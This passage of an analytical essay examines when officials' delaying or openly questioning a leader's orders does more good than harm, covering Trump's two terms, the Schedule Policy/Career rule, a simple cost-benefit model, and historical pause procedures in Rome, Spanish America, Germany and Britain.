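The same fear discouraged open objection. When a senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency questioned an unusual request, which was part of her job, her superiors told her that the administrator had decided. They later took away some of her authority and had someone else sign.

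Kucinskas's sample included no Republicans, although she had described the study as neutrally as she could. She called this "really important to know about my results" at a talk reported in *The Loyalty Trap*, an article in the student newspaper The Scarlet & Black. So we can't learn from her interviews how conservative officials behaved under Obama, for example. And if slow-walking violates professional culture, officials who did it might not have admitted it to a sociologist. But she started at protest marches and talked mostly to Democrats, so her sample should have included more resisters than usual. Her finding fits badly with Rob Porter's estimate of how common slow-walking was around Trump, but he was describing a handful of West Wing aides, some of whom saw the president every day.

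Kucinskas and Mariana Costa Silveira's later paper, *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, compares American and Brazilian officials, using interviews with 79 Americans who served under Trump and 82 Brazilians who served under Jair Bolsonaro.

### The number nobody has

None of these researchers measured how often a leader reconsidered after officials delayed an order, and no other study seems to have done it. It would be very hard, because a researcher would need a full list of the leader's orders, including informal spoken ones, and would need to know which of them officials held back and what the leader would have wanted after a day's thought. Nixon's tapes provide some of this information for his presidency. Mueller's report provides a partial list for Trump. Aides slow-walked four of the 24 requests counted earlier, but Mueller did not report that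 Trump withdrew any of the four.

Memoirs can't show what share of delayed orders were rash. Two aides might each write about three rash orders that they delayed until the president dropped them, even if one aide delayed ten orders in all and the other delayed a hundred. Readers couldn't tell from the books that the second aide also delayed 97 orders needlessly.

The 97 are missing for understandable reasons. An official who stalled a sound order may never learn that it was sound, and if he does, he is unlikely to write about it in a book. The leader doesn't know the order was stalled, and the people harmed by the delay usually see only a slow government.

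There is also a bias in the other direction. Officials carry out some rash orders at once, and nobody can say how many of those a day's delay would have stopped. But these orders at least tend to cause visible disasters, which journalists and historians investigate.

### Who is entitled to delay?

Even if somebody produced a number showing that delay usually helped, many people would still object. They argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, whom the people elect, and that officials have none of their own. On this view, an official who delays a lawful order because he disagrees with it is using the president's power against him, and voters can't remove that official. James Sherk, who worked on Trump's first White House staff, made roughly this case at a forum that Kucinskas described to Grossmann. Sherk believes that federal employees resisted Trump's policies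 and that it should be easier to fire those who do not serve the president. His colleague Michael Rigas put it more mildly, saying he wanted to remove people who can't or won't improve at their jobs. Kucinskas opposes their position, but she seems to have reported it fairly.

The weakest premise is that officials have no authority of their own. *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (Ingber, 2018) points out that Congress often gives powers directly to particular officials, and that they get further authority from the courts and from presidents. So an official who holds up an order may be answering to Congress. Hagel was in this position over the Guantánamo transfers. Haldeman and Cohn were not, because no statute gave them a say over which presidential papers survived.

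Ingber, a law professor, places herself loosely among those who welcome internal checks on presidents, but she thinks they too make a mistake, by treating resistance inside the government as good in itself. Constraint often blocks good actions as well as bad ones, and people will disagree about which kind it blocked at Guantánamo. Members of Congress and judges who count on civil servants to restrain a president may also stop doing it themselves. Ingber does not think internal checks would last long if the external ones failed, because officials get their power to resist from Congress and the courts.

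She defines resistance very broadly, as any action or inaction inside the executive branch that hinders movement. This includes what she calls "neutral friction", which slows everything whatever its merits, and which she separates from resistance on grounds of law, ethics, evidence and simple policy disagreement. Abadi's caution and the procurement officers' low morale don't fit neatly into any of these categories, but they are closer to friction than to policy disagreement. An official who describes his policy disagreement as friction ("it's with the lawyers") can slow an order without having to defend his objection to it.

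Claims about what voters wanted are harder to settle. Voters had chosen to close Guantánamo, but nobody voted for the lie-detector tests at the State Department. Still, an official who decides for himself which orders the voters meant takes on a large responsibility. In February 2026 David Bier, who later testified to a Senate committee, wrote on social media that service members should refuse unethical orders "whether illegal or not". A commentary from the Civitas Institute treats this as the "resistance" view of the civil service. But Bier was recommending refusal, which a superior would notice more easily than delay.

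Nou offers the most exact test of when officials may openly defy a superior. Her starting point is a "reciprocal hierarchy", in which appointees give the orders but are supposed to hear what career staff know first. When appointees stop listening, she argues, disobedience can sometimes repair the process. Michael Herz lists her five conditions in his Jotwell review and notes that she set work slowdowns aside. The right-hand column below extends her conditions to covert stalling.

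| Nou's condition for open disobedience | Can covert stalling meet it? |
|---|---|
| Superiors have stopped hearing officials' expertise | Yes; the EPA official could probably have claimed this |
| Officials have tried every internal route that might work | Sometimes, but Cohn took the letter while open argument was still working |
| They keep to their own expertise and their profession's norms | Doubtful, since Kucinskas's civil servants thought slow-walking broke those norms |
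| They accept the legal consequences | No, because hiding the delay avoids them |
| The order clearly violates the law, scientific integrity or morality | It depends on the order; a notice to leave a trade agreement did not |

Covert stalling also defeats the purpose of the conditions. If the problem is that the leader isn't hearing what officials know, hiding the delay from him leaves him no better informed. Herz adds that the test ignores how serious the violation is, and he would want the disobedience to be proportionate to it. He and Nou both take seriously the reply that an unhappy official can resign, though Nou thinks resigning also harms the government and the person who leaves. Herz reports her warning that defiance is bound to provoke a presidential backlash, which may damage the administration long after the order itself.

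Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, took a more practical approach in *The Ethics of Dissent*. She called career officials who work against their superiors' wishes "guerrillas". Some of them were right and some were badly mistaken, and she doubted that managers could get rid of them altogether. She advised managers to listen to dissenters and give them several ways to object. That is hard for a leader to do, as the men who confronted Nixon found.

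### When would delay be worth it?

Whatever one thinks about legitimacy, it helps to see what would have to be true for delay to do more good than harm. Suppose officials delay every order they receive. Call the share of rash orders *p*, the chance that a delayed rash order is withdrawn *w*, the harm avoided when that happens *H*, and the cost of delaying a sound order *c*. On average, delay pays if

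*p* × *w* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Even for a rash order, *w* is below 1 because the leader may never get the relevant facts, or may lose patience and send the order through someone else.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one order in twenty is rash, so *p* is 0.05. Half the rash orders are withdrawn after a delay, each withdrawal prevents 100 units of harm, and delaying a sound order causes 1 unit. On average, delay then prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units of harm per order and causes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. It would still prevent more harm than it causes if only one rash order in five were withdrawn.

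If *c* is 4 instead of 1, the loss from delay rises to 3.8 and outweighs the gain. This happens whenever *c* is above about 2.6, and nobody knows on which side of that figure real governments fall. Spenkuch and his colleagues have the nearest thing to a measured cost, at about 1 percent of a contract's value, but the officers they studied were doing ordinary work under a president they disliked. Each month of delay in desegregating the Army did far more harm than that. The result depends just as much on the leader. If only one order in a hundred is rash and *c* is 1, delay gains 0.5 and loses 0.99, so a habit that makes sense under an impulsive president does harm under a careful one.

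But officials rarely delay everything. They choose which orders to hold back, and they may stop some for good. Suppose they stop 80 percent of the rash orders, which gains 0.05 × 0.8 × 100, or 4 units. They also stop some of the sound ones because they misjudge or dislike them. Losing a sound order entirely is worse than getting it late, so count each one stopped as a loss of 20 units. If officials stop 10 percent of the sound orders, the loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.9 units. If they stop 30 percent, it is 5.7.

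| What officials do | Gain per order | Cost per order | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay everything, at a cost of 1 for each sound order | 2.5 | 0.95 | +1.55 |
| Delay everything, at a cost of 4 for each sound order | 2.5 | 3.8 | −1.3 |
| Stop 80% of rash orders and 10% of sound ones | 4 | 1.9 | +2.1 |
| Stop 80% of rash orders and 30% of sound ones | 4 | 5.7 | −1.7 |

Delaying selectively is better than delaying everything, provided officials choose well. They break even if they block about 21 percent of sound orders. Even in the good case, out of every hundred orders they stop four rash ones and nine or ten sound ones, so most of the orders they block are sound. Their delay does more good than harm only because rash orders are so much more harmful. If a rash order did 40 units of harm instead of 100, the gain from stopping rash orders would be 1.6, and delay would do more harm than good.

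An official also weighs the consequences for himself. If he carries out a rash order, he may share the blame for it, as Dean and Ehrlichman would have if somebody had firebombed Brookings. If he quietly stalls a sound order, the public loses 20 units and he probably loses nothing, because nobody finds out. These incentives push him to stall too much. But where superiors watch closely and punish people who ask questions, he is safer doing whatever they want. The EPA official who lost part of her authority said that in her office "mostly we held our nose and signed".

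## Trump's second term: fewer officials able to delay

Cohn, Porter and McGahn delayed Trump's orders in his first term. He had hired all three aides himself and could have dismissed any of them on the spot if he had known what they were doing. He chose people differently for his second term. On 15 January 2025, five days before he returned to office, he posted on Truth Social, his social network, that nobody should send him people who had worked with or been endorsed by certain critics, including Mattis, Haley and Milley.

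Trump also moved faster against officials who refused than he had in his first term, when Jeff Sessions declined for months to take back the Russia investigation and kept his job until November 2018. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the US attorney in eastern Virginia, reportedly thought there was too little evidence to prosecute James Comey, the former FBI director. Siebert left under pressure on 19 September. The next day Trump posted a message to his attorney general, Pam Bondi, saying "We can't delay any longer". He replaced Siebert with Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never prosecuted a case, and within a week a grand jury had indicted Comey. In November a judge dismissed the charges, ruling that Halligan's appointment was unlawful.

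In 2017 Trump bypassed McGahn and gave a message to Corey Lewandowski, who never delivered it. The replacement in 2025 did what Trump wanted within days.

The administration tried to screen career staff too. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the civil service system, added an essay question to federal job applications. AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, sued. It said applicants had to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. On 11 September 2026 a judge ruled that the question probably violated the First Amendment, and OPM replaced it.

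### Schedule Policy/Career

Until 2026 the president could dismiss about 4,000 political appointees at will. The government could fire most of its roughly two million other employees only for reasons such as misconduct or poor performance, and they could appeal, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). *Schedule Policy/Career*, a new job category, keeps the ordinary hiring process but removes those protections. Trump first created it in October 2020 as "Schedule F", but he left office before anyone used it, and Joe Biden cancelled it.

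Trump revived the idea on his first day back, and OPM published the final rule in February 2026 as *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026). It applies to jobs that are "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating", a phrase from existing law that OPM shortens to "policy-influencing". The reasons OPM gave for removing people quickly include "subversion of presidential directives", as the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* reports, and that phrase describes covert stalling fairly well. But an agency can dismiss someone in these jobs without giving a reason, so it does not have to prove subversion. An official who openly tells her superior that an order is a mistake can be dismissed as easily as one who secretly stalls it, and she is much easier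 to identify.

OPM estimated that the rule would cover about 50,000 posts. On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order moving just under 8,000 into Schedule Policy/Career, 97 percent of them at GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale, or higher. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*, the posts include those of regulation writers, programme managers, senior staff in policy offices and lawyers who help set agency policy. These officials are the best placed to ask for another legal review. An official told reporters there were no plans to add more posts, though the administration did not rule it out.

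Agencies had one week to reclassify the jobs, according to *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) in Government Executive, a news site about the civil service. Getting to that point had taken more than sixteen months. OPM had to propose the rule, invite comments and consider them. It received more than 40,500, and about 94 percent opposed the change, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). Even a president determined to stop officials from delaying him had to wait for an ordinary procedure, and there is no sign that anyone at OPM dragged it out.

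No court appears to have blocked the rule or the June order by early December 2026. Several unions dropped or held back their own suits to join one in Maryland, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*. A second case, *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, had been running in Washington since February 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for it goes up to mid-November and lists no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss for lack of jurisdiction. In October the plaintiffs asked the judge to let seven affected employees give evidence under pseudonyms, and the government opposed the request. The plaintiffs also filed a statement from Erez Reuveni, a lawyer the Justice Department dismissed in 2025 after he told a judge that it had deported a man by mistake.

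In other cases the administration has claimed an even broader power, dismissing career employees, including immigration judges, on the theory that Article II of the Constitution lets the president remove them regardless of civil service law. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected that theory, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In June, the full federal appeals court that handles many civil service cases had agreed to hear another challenge. If the administration wins, presidents will be able to fire almost any career official without Schedule Policy/Career.

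### The supporters' case

Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, told reporters that the June order was "about accountability" and "a restoration, in our mind, of the democratic process". He argued that the president is the only person in the executive branch whom Americans elect, so the people carrying out policy must be willing to follow his directives. In *OPM's Final "Schedule Policy/Career" Rule is Published*, written for the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, Bannan (2026) similarly argued that government "must also be accountable to administrations and the American public". The group had little reason to flatter Trump, who had put it on his January list of endorsers he did not want.

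Supporters of Schedule Policy/Career can point to officials who hid things from Trump in his first term, some of whom boasted about it. But the best-known culprits were political appointees, whom he could already dismiss, so the rule would not have stopped Cohn from taking the KORUS letter. The evidence against career staff is thinner, since few of the civil servants Kucinskas interviewed reported slow-walking. The strongest example is the Pentagon's handling of Guantánamo transfers, which frustrated Obama, so a rule like this would have helped a Democratic president too.

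Kupor also promised that there would be no loyalty tests and that whistleblowers would keep their protections, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. Everett Kelley, AFGE's president, predicted that employees would be "afraid for their jobs if they speak out". Both men were predicting how managers would use a power they had only just received. Even if an agency kept all of Kupor's promises, it could still frighten a regulation writer out of asking an awkward question.

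### Dismissing the people who oversee nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after the American nuclear stockpile. Its fairly small federal staff supervises tens of thousands of contractors. On the evening of 13 February 2025, the department began dismissing NNSA employees as part of a government-wide purge of probationary workers, who are usually new to their jobs and have fewer protections.

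The Associated Press reported that up to 350 people lost their jobs. About 30 percent of the cuts fell on the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. By late Friday night the agency's acting director, Teresa Robbins, had rescinded all but 28 of the dismissals. The department said it had dismissed fewer than 50 people, mostly in administrative and clerical jobs. The counts may partly differ because the department counted only dismissals it meant to keep, but that would not explain the whole gap.

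The agency then had trouble telling people they could come back, because it had already cut off their work email. Employees may also choose not to return after their dismissals are rescinded. The reports are therefore better evidence that the agency tried to bring back all but 28 people than of how many returned.

This is as close to a confirmed rash order as anything in either of Trump's terms. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, later said in a television interview that he had probably moved too quickly and that the department had reversed its mistake within 24 hours. If someone had held the letters until Monday, most of the recipients would never have known they were at risk.

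But managers could object before the letters went out. NPR reported that they had been able to argue for keeping particular employees, in no more than 200 characters each. They knew what the jobs involved, but had only a sentence or two to explain it to people working at great speed. A secret delay would have given the department more time, and so would an extra day to read the objections properly.

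There is no evidence that Trump knew about the NNSA dismissals in advance. The pressure came through OPM. In September 2025 a judge ruled that OPM's role in the wider purge was unlawful, and the government's appeal was still pending in late August 2026.

### Orders carried out first and reversed later

The Department of Education acted almost as quickly on its teacher-training grants. On 5 February 2025 its acting secretary told staff to end grants that conflicted with the administration's opposition to diversity programmes. Seven employees reviewed the grants in about a week. Within two weeks the department had cancelled 104 of 109 grants in two programmes, worth more than $600 million, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Strikes Down Mass Termination of Education Grants Tied to DEI*. By June the department had not answered any of the recipients who had objected.

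Eight states sued, and in September 2026, about nineteen months after the grants ended, a judge threw out the directive, partly because it never defined what it prohibited. Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026) explains that her ruling did not restore the money because she had earlier decided that another court handles such claims. Nobody in the department seems to have reconsidered. The administration would have seen a civil servant who insisted on a definition of "diversity" in February 2025 as slow-walking, but that person would have been raising the problem that later helped defeat the directive in court.

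Trump reconsidered his tariffs himself. He announced steep duties on imports from dozens of countries on 2 April 2025, and the higher rates took effect just after midnight on 9 April. About thirteen hours later he suspended most of them for 90 days, keeping a 10 percent tariff and raising the rate on China. Investors had been selling American government bonds, and Trump said people were getting "yippy". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that pausing had been the strategy all along, which would make the order a negotiating move rather than a rash decision. In 2017 Sonny Perdue had helped stop the withdrawal from NAFTA by showing Trump which states it would hurt most, but in 2025 Trump seems to have changed his mind because of the bond market, after the tariffs were in force.

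| Order | How quickly officials acted | Who reversed it, and how long that took |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss NNSA staff, February 2025 | One evening | The agency, about a day later, except for 28 people |
| Cancel teacher-training grants, February 2025 | Two weeks | A judge, after about 19 months, without restoring the money |
| Raise tariffs, April 2025 | A week after the announcement | Trump, in part, about 13 hours after they took effect |
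| Lay off staff during the October 2025 shutdown | Within the 43-day shutdown | A judge; about 4,200 people had received notices |
| Fire the new US attorney in Seattle, July 2026 | Less than an hour after he took the oath | A judge, after 11 weeks; the government said it would appeal |

The shutdown case comes from Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'* and the Seattle case from CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump's firing of top federal prosecutor in Seattle*. These five cases are striking ones, so they can't show how often orders that officials carried out quickly went wrong. Most such orders that nobody challenged never reached a judge or a newspaper.

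### What still slowed orders

Courts caused much of the delay, often by enforcing limits that Congress had written. In October 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the Forest Service from moving its headquarters from Washington to Salt Lake City while a lawsuit continued. Congress had barred the agency's parent department from reorganising without approval. KPCW's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from moving Forest Service headquarters to Utah* (2026) reports that he found the department had "almost certainly been violating those restrictions". His order protected employees before most of the harm was done. Congress also delayed new White House rules on grants until at least mid-December. Education Week counted more than 100 lawsuits against the administration's education policies alone, most of them unfinished.

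Judges, like presidents, depend on officials to carry out their orders. In March 2026 a court restored the union contract covering more than 320,000 employees of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and it later blocked two more attempts to end the contract. In November the judge said that the department was "subverting" her order, but a higher court had suspended her latest ruling and she could not change it during the appeal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: VA is “subverting” court order in union case*). Judges normally presume that officials act properly and in good faith, but *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) collects cases in which judges had stopped presuming this of the administration.

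The White House also delayed spending that Congress had approved. Its budget office released some of the 2025 money for education research more than a year later than usual, leaving only months to spend it before it expired, and was still withholding more than $465 million for 2026. Russell Vought, who runs the office, had earlier described controlling the release of funds as a way for presidents to impose their priorities, according to Education Week. Delaying an appropriation until it expires defeats it, so if Vought was holding the money back to impose the president's priorities, he was using the same technique against Congress that he complained about in other officials.

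There is little evidence that Trump's own subordinates have slow-walked his orders. AFGE says most of the layoffs a judge paused in May 2025 never took place, even after the Supreme Court lifted her order. Some agencies may have been in no hurry to carry them out, but employees had also been leaving under the government's paid resignation offer, so managers may have had fewer people left to lay off.

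### Comparing the two terms

| | First term | Second term, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Close aides | Several opposed his trade and military policies | Trump ruled out people linked to his critics |
| Career posts he could fill with at-will staff | None; nobody used Schedule F | Just under 8,000 since June 2026 |
| Official who openly refused | Sessions stayed for more than a year | Siebert left within days |
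| Accounts of aides stalling | *Fear*, the Mueller report, Taylor's essay | Nothing comparable seems to have appeared |
| Where orders met resistance | Inside the White House and in court | Mostly in court |

The contrast between Trump's two terms is real but easy to exaggerate. No aide slowed down his first travel ban, which took effect within hours of his signing it in January 2017, stranded travellers at airports and lasted about a week before a judge suspended it. In both 2017 and 2025, he got quick results when he signed something publicly and the officials receiving it had clear instructions, much as Neustadt would have expected.

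The orders were also different. In Trump's first term, aides mainly stalled orders to leave trade agreements or interfere with an investigation of him. In 2025 he issued many orders soon after taking office. Allies had drafted many of them during his four years out of power, and several targeted the civil service itself. In 2024 the Supreme Court had also given presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, although that did not protect aides like McGahn who feared becoming suspects.

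Schedule Policy/Career covered nobody until June 2026, so it also does not explain why delay seems to have declined before then. Any earlier change came from Trump's choice of aides, his dismissals and the fear they caused, but it is hard to separate the effects of these from the effect of his having learned how the job worked.

The absence of stories about stalling is weak evidence that officials aren't doing it, because those with the most to lose have good reason to stay quiet. Historians of the second term may also have less evidence than Woodward and Mueller did. In September 2026 a judge ruled that a plan to cut the staff of FEMA, the disaster relief agency, by about half was unlawful. She also sanctioned the government because officials had deleted Signal messages about the cuts, so any objections or excuses for delay in those messages may be lost.

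## Legal ways to suspend or question an order openly

Haldeman had a private understanding with Nixon that he could delay an order for a day or two, but it protected nobody else on the staff. Some states have rules that allow a similar pause. The four examples below differ in who can start the pause and what happens when it ends.

| | Who pauses the order | Grounds | How long | Who decides in the end | Record |
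|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 4th century | Nobody; the pause is automatic | The emperor has ordered an unusually harsh punishment | 30 days | The emperor | None required |
| Spanish America | Viceroys, judges and other royal officials | Somebody misinformed the king, or obeying would do grave harm | Until the king answers | The king | The official's petition to the king |
| Germany | Any civil servant who doubts the order | The order seems unlawful | Until a higher superior answers | The higher superior | Written confirmation, if the official asks for it |
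| Britain | The official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending | The spending breaks the rules, wastes money or won't work | Until the minister answers | The minister | An exchange of letters, usually published |

### Thirty days in Rome

In 390 a crowd in Thessalonica lynched Butheric, the Roman garrison commander, according to the historian John Curran, quoted on the website Brewminate. Theodosius ordered a reprisal, and his soldiers killed many people, 7,000 by one later account. Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, wrote to the emperor that he had revoked the order too late. Unlike the second ship Athens sent to Mytilene, the revocation did not arrive before the killing. Ambrose refused Theodosius communion until he had done public penance, and readmitted him at Christmas.

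Church historians of the next generations added that Theodosius then made a law to stop this happening again. A law of this kind survives in the Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection. It required officials to hold the condemned under close guard for thirty days before carrying out a punishment if the emperor had ordered one harsher than his usual practice.

The law is dated August 382, eight years before the massacre, and was issued at Verona to a prefect named Flavianus. In 382 Theodosius was in the eastern half of the empire, and his co-emperor Gratian ruled Italy. But in the summer of 390 Theodosius was in Italy, and a well-known Flavianus held the prefecture at about that time, so many historians think a copyist wrote down the wrong year. Those who keep the earlier date credit the law to Gratian and suspect that church writers linked it to the massacre because that made a better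 story. Neither date fits the account of the church historian Theodoret, in which Ambrose demanded the law as a condition of readmitting the emperor at Christmas, because both dates are in August.

Theodosius had certainly ordered legal pauses before the massacre. Di Berardino's *Christian Liturgical Time and Torture (Cod. Theod. 9,35,4 and 5)* describes his laws of 380 and 389, which suspended trials involving torture, and then bodily punishments, during Lent. He made them out of reverence for the season, and they applied whether or not anyone had acted in anger.

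The thirty-day rule probably would not have saved Thessalonica, because it covered condemned people whom officials could lock up, whereas the emperor had sent soldiers against a city. The two versions of the rule also differ on what should happen after the thirty days. In Theodoret's version, a form of pause-and-confirm, officials had to bring the written sentence back to the emperor so that he could reconsider it calmly. Under the law in the Code, nobody had to go back to him, so the punishment would go ahead unless he remembered to stop it. Anyone who designs a pause, including for AI systems that pause and ask, has to choose whether the order waits for confirmation or goes ahead by default. No surviving source seems to name a prisoner whom the thirty days saved.

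### "I obey but do not comply"

In Spanish America, officials could pause the king's orders themselves. An official who thought a royal order mistaken would kiss the document and place it on his head as a sign of respect. He then declared *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not comply", meaning that he recognised the king's authority but would not carry out the order, and petitioned the king to reconsider.

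The practice came from medieval Castile. In 1387 King Juan I accepted that officials should obey, but not carry out, royal letters that broke the law. Lawyers reasoned that a just king could not want an injustice, so if his order would cause one, somebody must have misinformed him. This is close to the idea of a rash order. The laws for Spanish America, compiled in 1680, let officials hold back an order that somebody had obtained by deceiving the king. Otherwise they had to carry it out while their petition was pending, unless doing so would cause open scandal or irreparable harm.

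The most important documented use concerned the New Laws of 1542. Charles V intended them to protect Indigenous people from the settlers, many of whom held an *encomienda*, a royal grant of a community's tribute and labour. The laws banned enslaving Indigenous people, stopped new grants, and required existing grants to return to the Crown when their holders died. Charles sent Francisco Tello de Sandoval, a member of his Council of the Indies, to enforce them in Mexico. The Spanish text of *Leyes y ordenanzas nuevamente hechas por S. M.* opens with a meeting in Mexico City on 13 March 1544 between Tello, the viceroy Antonio de Mendoza and two judges.

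The settlers protested, and Tello and Mendoza suspended the most disputed provisions while a delegation sailed to Spain to petition the king. In October 1545 Charles gave up the ban on inheriting encomiendas. Wikipedia's *Obedezco pero no cumplo* links the phrase to a reply from Mendoza to the king. That is weak evidence of what he said, but the account of the suspension does not depend on it.

In Peru the viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing the laws. The settlers rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro and killed the viceroy in battle in January 1546. The introduction to *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook, attributes the revocations to settler opposition in both Peru and Mexico. Mexico had no comparable war, which is a good argument for what Mendoza and Tello did.

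But the settlers who asked for the delay were the people the laws restrained. Those who owed the tribute and labour had no part in the petition and went on providing both. Charles had issued the laws after years of argument about the treatment of Indigenous people, so they were hardly rash. During the suspension he learned mainly how hard the settlers would fight. His withdrawal of the ban is, in this case, better evidence of the settlers' power than of whether the ban was wise.

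Local elites elsewhere used legal argument in the same way. *A interpretação das leis reais* examines a treatise published in Lima in 1604 and a 1684 defence of the settlers of São Paulo, in Portuguese Brazil. It argues that colonial authorities could reinterpret, ignore or even disobey royal laws without being seen as opponents of the monarchy. The Spanish procedure made this easier because it set no deadline. A letter could take months to cross the Atlantic, and if the king did not reply, the order stayed suspended.

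### Germany's duty to object

In Germany, a civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must object. Lawyers call this *remonstration*. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act sets out the steps for federal officials, and a similar law covers state and municipal officials.

The official must first raise her doubts with her immediate superior, without delay. If he upholds the order and she still thinks it unlawful, she must take her doubts to the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, she has to carry it out, but she is no longer personally responsible for its legality. She can insist on written confirmation. In an emergency, when there is no time to reach the higher superior, she has to act at once and can ask for written confirmation afterwards.

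Even if the order is confirmed, the official must refuse it if it would violate human dignity or make her commit an offence that she could recognise as one.

In an invented example, the head of a city housing office tells a clerk to reject a family's application for rent support, but she thinks the law entitles them to it. She raises her objection with him and then with the head of the department, who confirms the rejection in writing, and she sends it. The family can challenge the decision in court, and if they win, the file shows who made the mistake. If he instead tells her to put a false date on the application so that it misses the deadline, she has to refuse however many superiors confirm the order, because falsifying the file is a crime.

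Remonstration would have dealt with some of Nixon's orders better than his staff did. His order to count officials with Jewish surnames so that the White House could move them is the kind that the human dignity exception is meant to stop. Remonstration would not have helped with Trump's letter ending the trade agreement with South Korea, because it covers only illegality. An official who thinks a lawful order is foolish can say so, but she has no formal way to take the objection further.

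Making the objection a duty also protects the person who raises it. In Germany, the EPA official who lost some of her authority after asking a question could have replied that the law required her to ask. A resentful superior could still pass her over for promotion. The decision also stays inside the hierarchy, so a department whose leaders agree can quickly confirm an unlawful order, and the public may never hear of the objection. Germany does not seem to publish a national count of remonstrations, so nobody can say how often superiors change their minds.

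### Britain's written directions

In Britain the permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department, is normally also its *accounting officer* and answers to Parliament for how it spends money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that fails any of four tests, the accounting officer must say so. The tests are regularity (the spending is lawful and authorised), propriety (it meets Parliament's expectations), value for money, and feasibility. If the minister still wants to proceed, the accounting officer asks for a written *ministerial direction*. Once the minister gives it, the official must comply, and the minister takes responsibility.

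Since 2011, the presumption has been that ministerial directions are published unless they must stay confidential, according to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's list of them. The accounting officer shows any confidential direction to the chairs of two parliamentary committees. In March 2026, a Treasury minister would not say whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

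The available counts of directions are incomplete and give only a rough picture by year. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 55 between 1990 and mid-2015, 50 of them before the 2010 election and five after it.

| Period | Directions |
|---|---|
| 1990 to the May 2010 election | 50, including several in election years |
| June 2010 to 2014 | None |
| 2015 | At least 6 |
| 2016 | At least 1 |
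| 2017 | None on the published list |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 |
| 2021 to 2026 | At least 1 each year |

The figures for 2018 to 2020 come from Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). Most of the 2020 directions concerned emergency support for businesses during the pandemic. An official could agree that the money had to go out quickly and still be unable to certify that it was good value, so a direction does not always mean that the official and the minister disagreed.

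### Kids Company

Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children and young people in London and Bristol, often ran short of cash. By 2015 it had received at least £42 million from central government, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2015). In April 2015 the Cabinet Office paid it a whole year's grant of £4.3 million at once to keep it solvent. In June the charity asked for another £3 million for a restructuring, and philanthropists would match that sum.

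On Friday 26 June Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, wrote to the two responsible ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, advising against it. His officials objected that the charity had not met the conditions of the April grant. They also did not trust its income forecasts, and they doubted that its managers were able or willing to restructure it.

The ministers replied on the Monday. In *Kids Company*, Letwin and Hancock (2015) acknowledged his concerns but directed him to pay, writing that promised changes in the charity's leadership and governance gave it "a realistic prospect of long-term viability". The direction would take effect only once the charity had agreed to detailed conditions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Kids Company funding* page, where the government published both letters.

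The Cabinet Office paid the £3 million on 30 July. The same day, the police announced that they were investigating allegations of abuse involving a children's charity. The Cabinet Office told the auditors that Kids Company had informed it of the allegations late that day, after the payment. On 3 August it cancelled the grant and asked for £2.1 million back. The charity closed on 5 August.

News that Kids Company might close seemed to prove Heaton right. Freeguard (2015), in *Firm direction*, quoted a colleague at the Institute for Government who called it "rapid vindication". MPs later criticised the ministers for overruling Heaton, according to Civil Service World's *Kids Company collapse*.

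The Official Receiver, who deals with failed companies, tried to have the charity's directors disqualified, but a High Court judge rejected the case. She found that Kids Company's way of working was high-risk but not unsustainable in principle. Police had cleared the charity, and without the unfounded allegations the restructuring would more likely than not have succeeded, according to the summary in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Re Keeping Kids Company* (2021). The judge ruled only on whether the directors were unfit to run a company, so Heaton could still have been right about whether the grant was a good use of public money. But the charity's collapse a week after the payment does not prove that he was.

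If Heaton had secretly delayed the payment by one more day, he would have saved the taxpayer £3 million, but only by luck, because nothing in his letter had to do with the allegations. The formal pause took a weekend, and the ministers used it to weigh his actual objections.

### How often did anyone reconsider?

The New Laws are the only case described here in which a ruler is known to have changed a decision after officials openly suspended it. No evidence shows how often the thirty days changed an emperor's mind, or how often German superiors give way.

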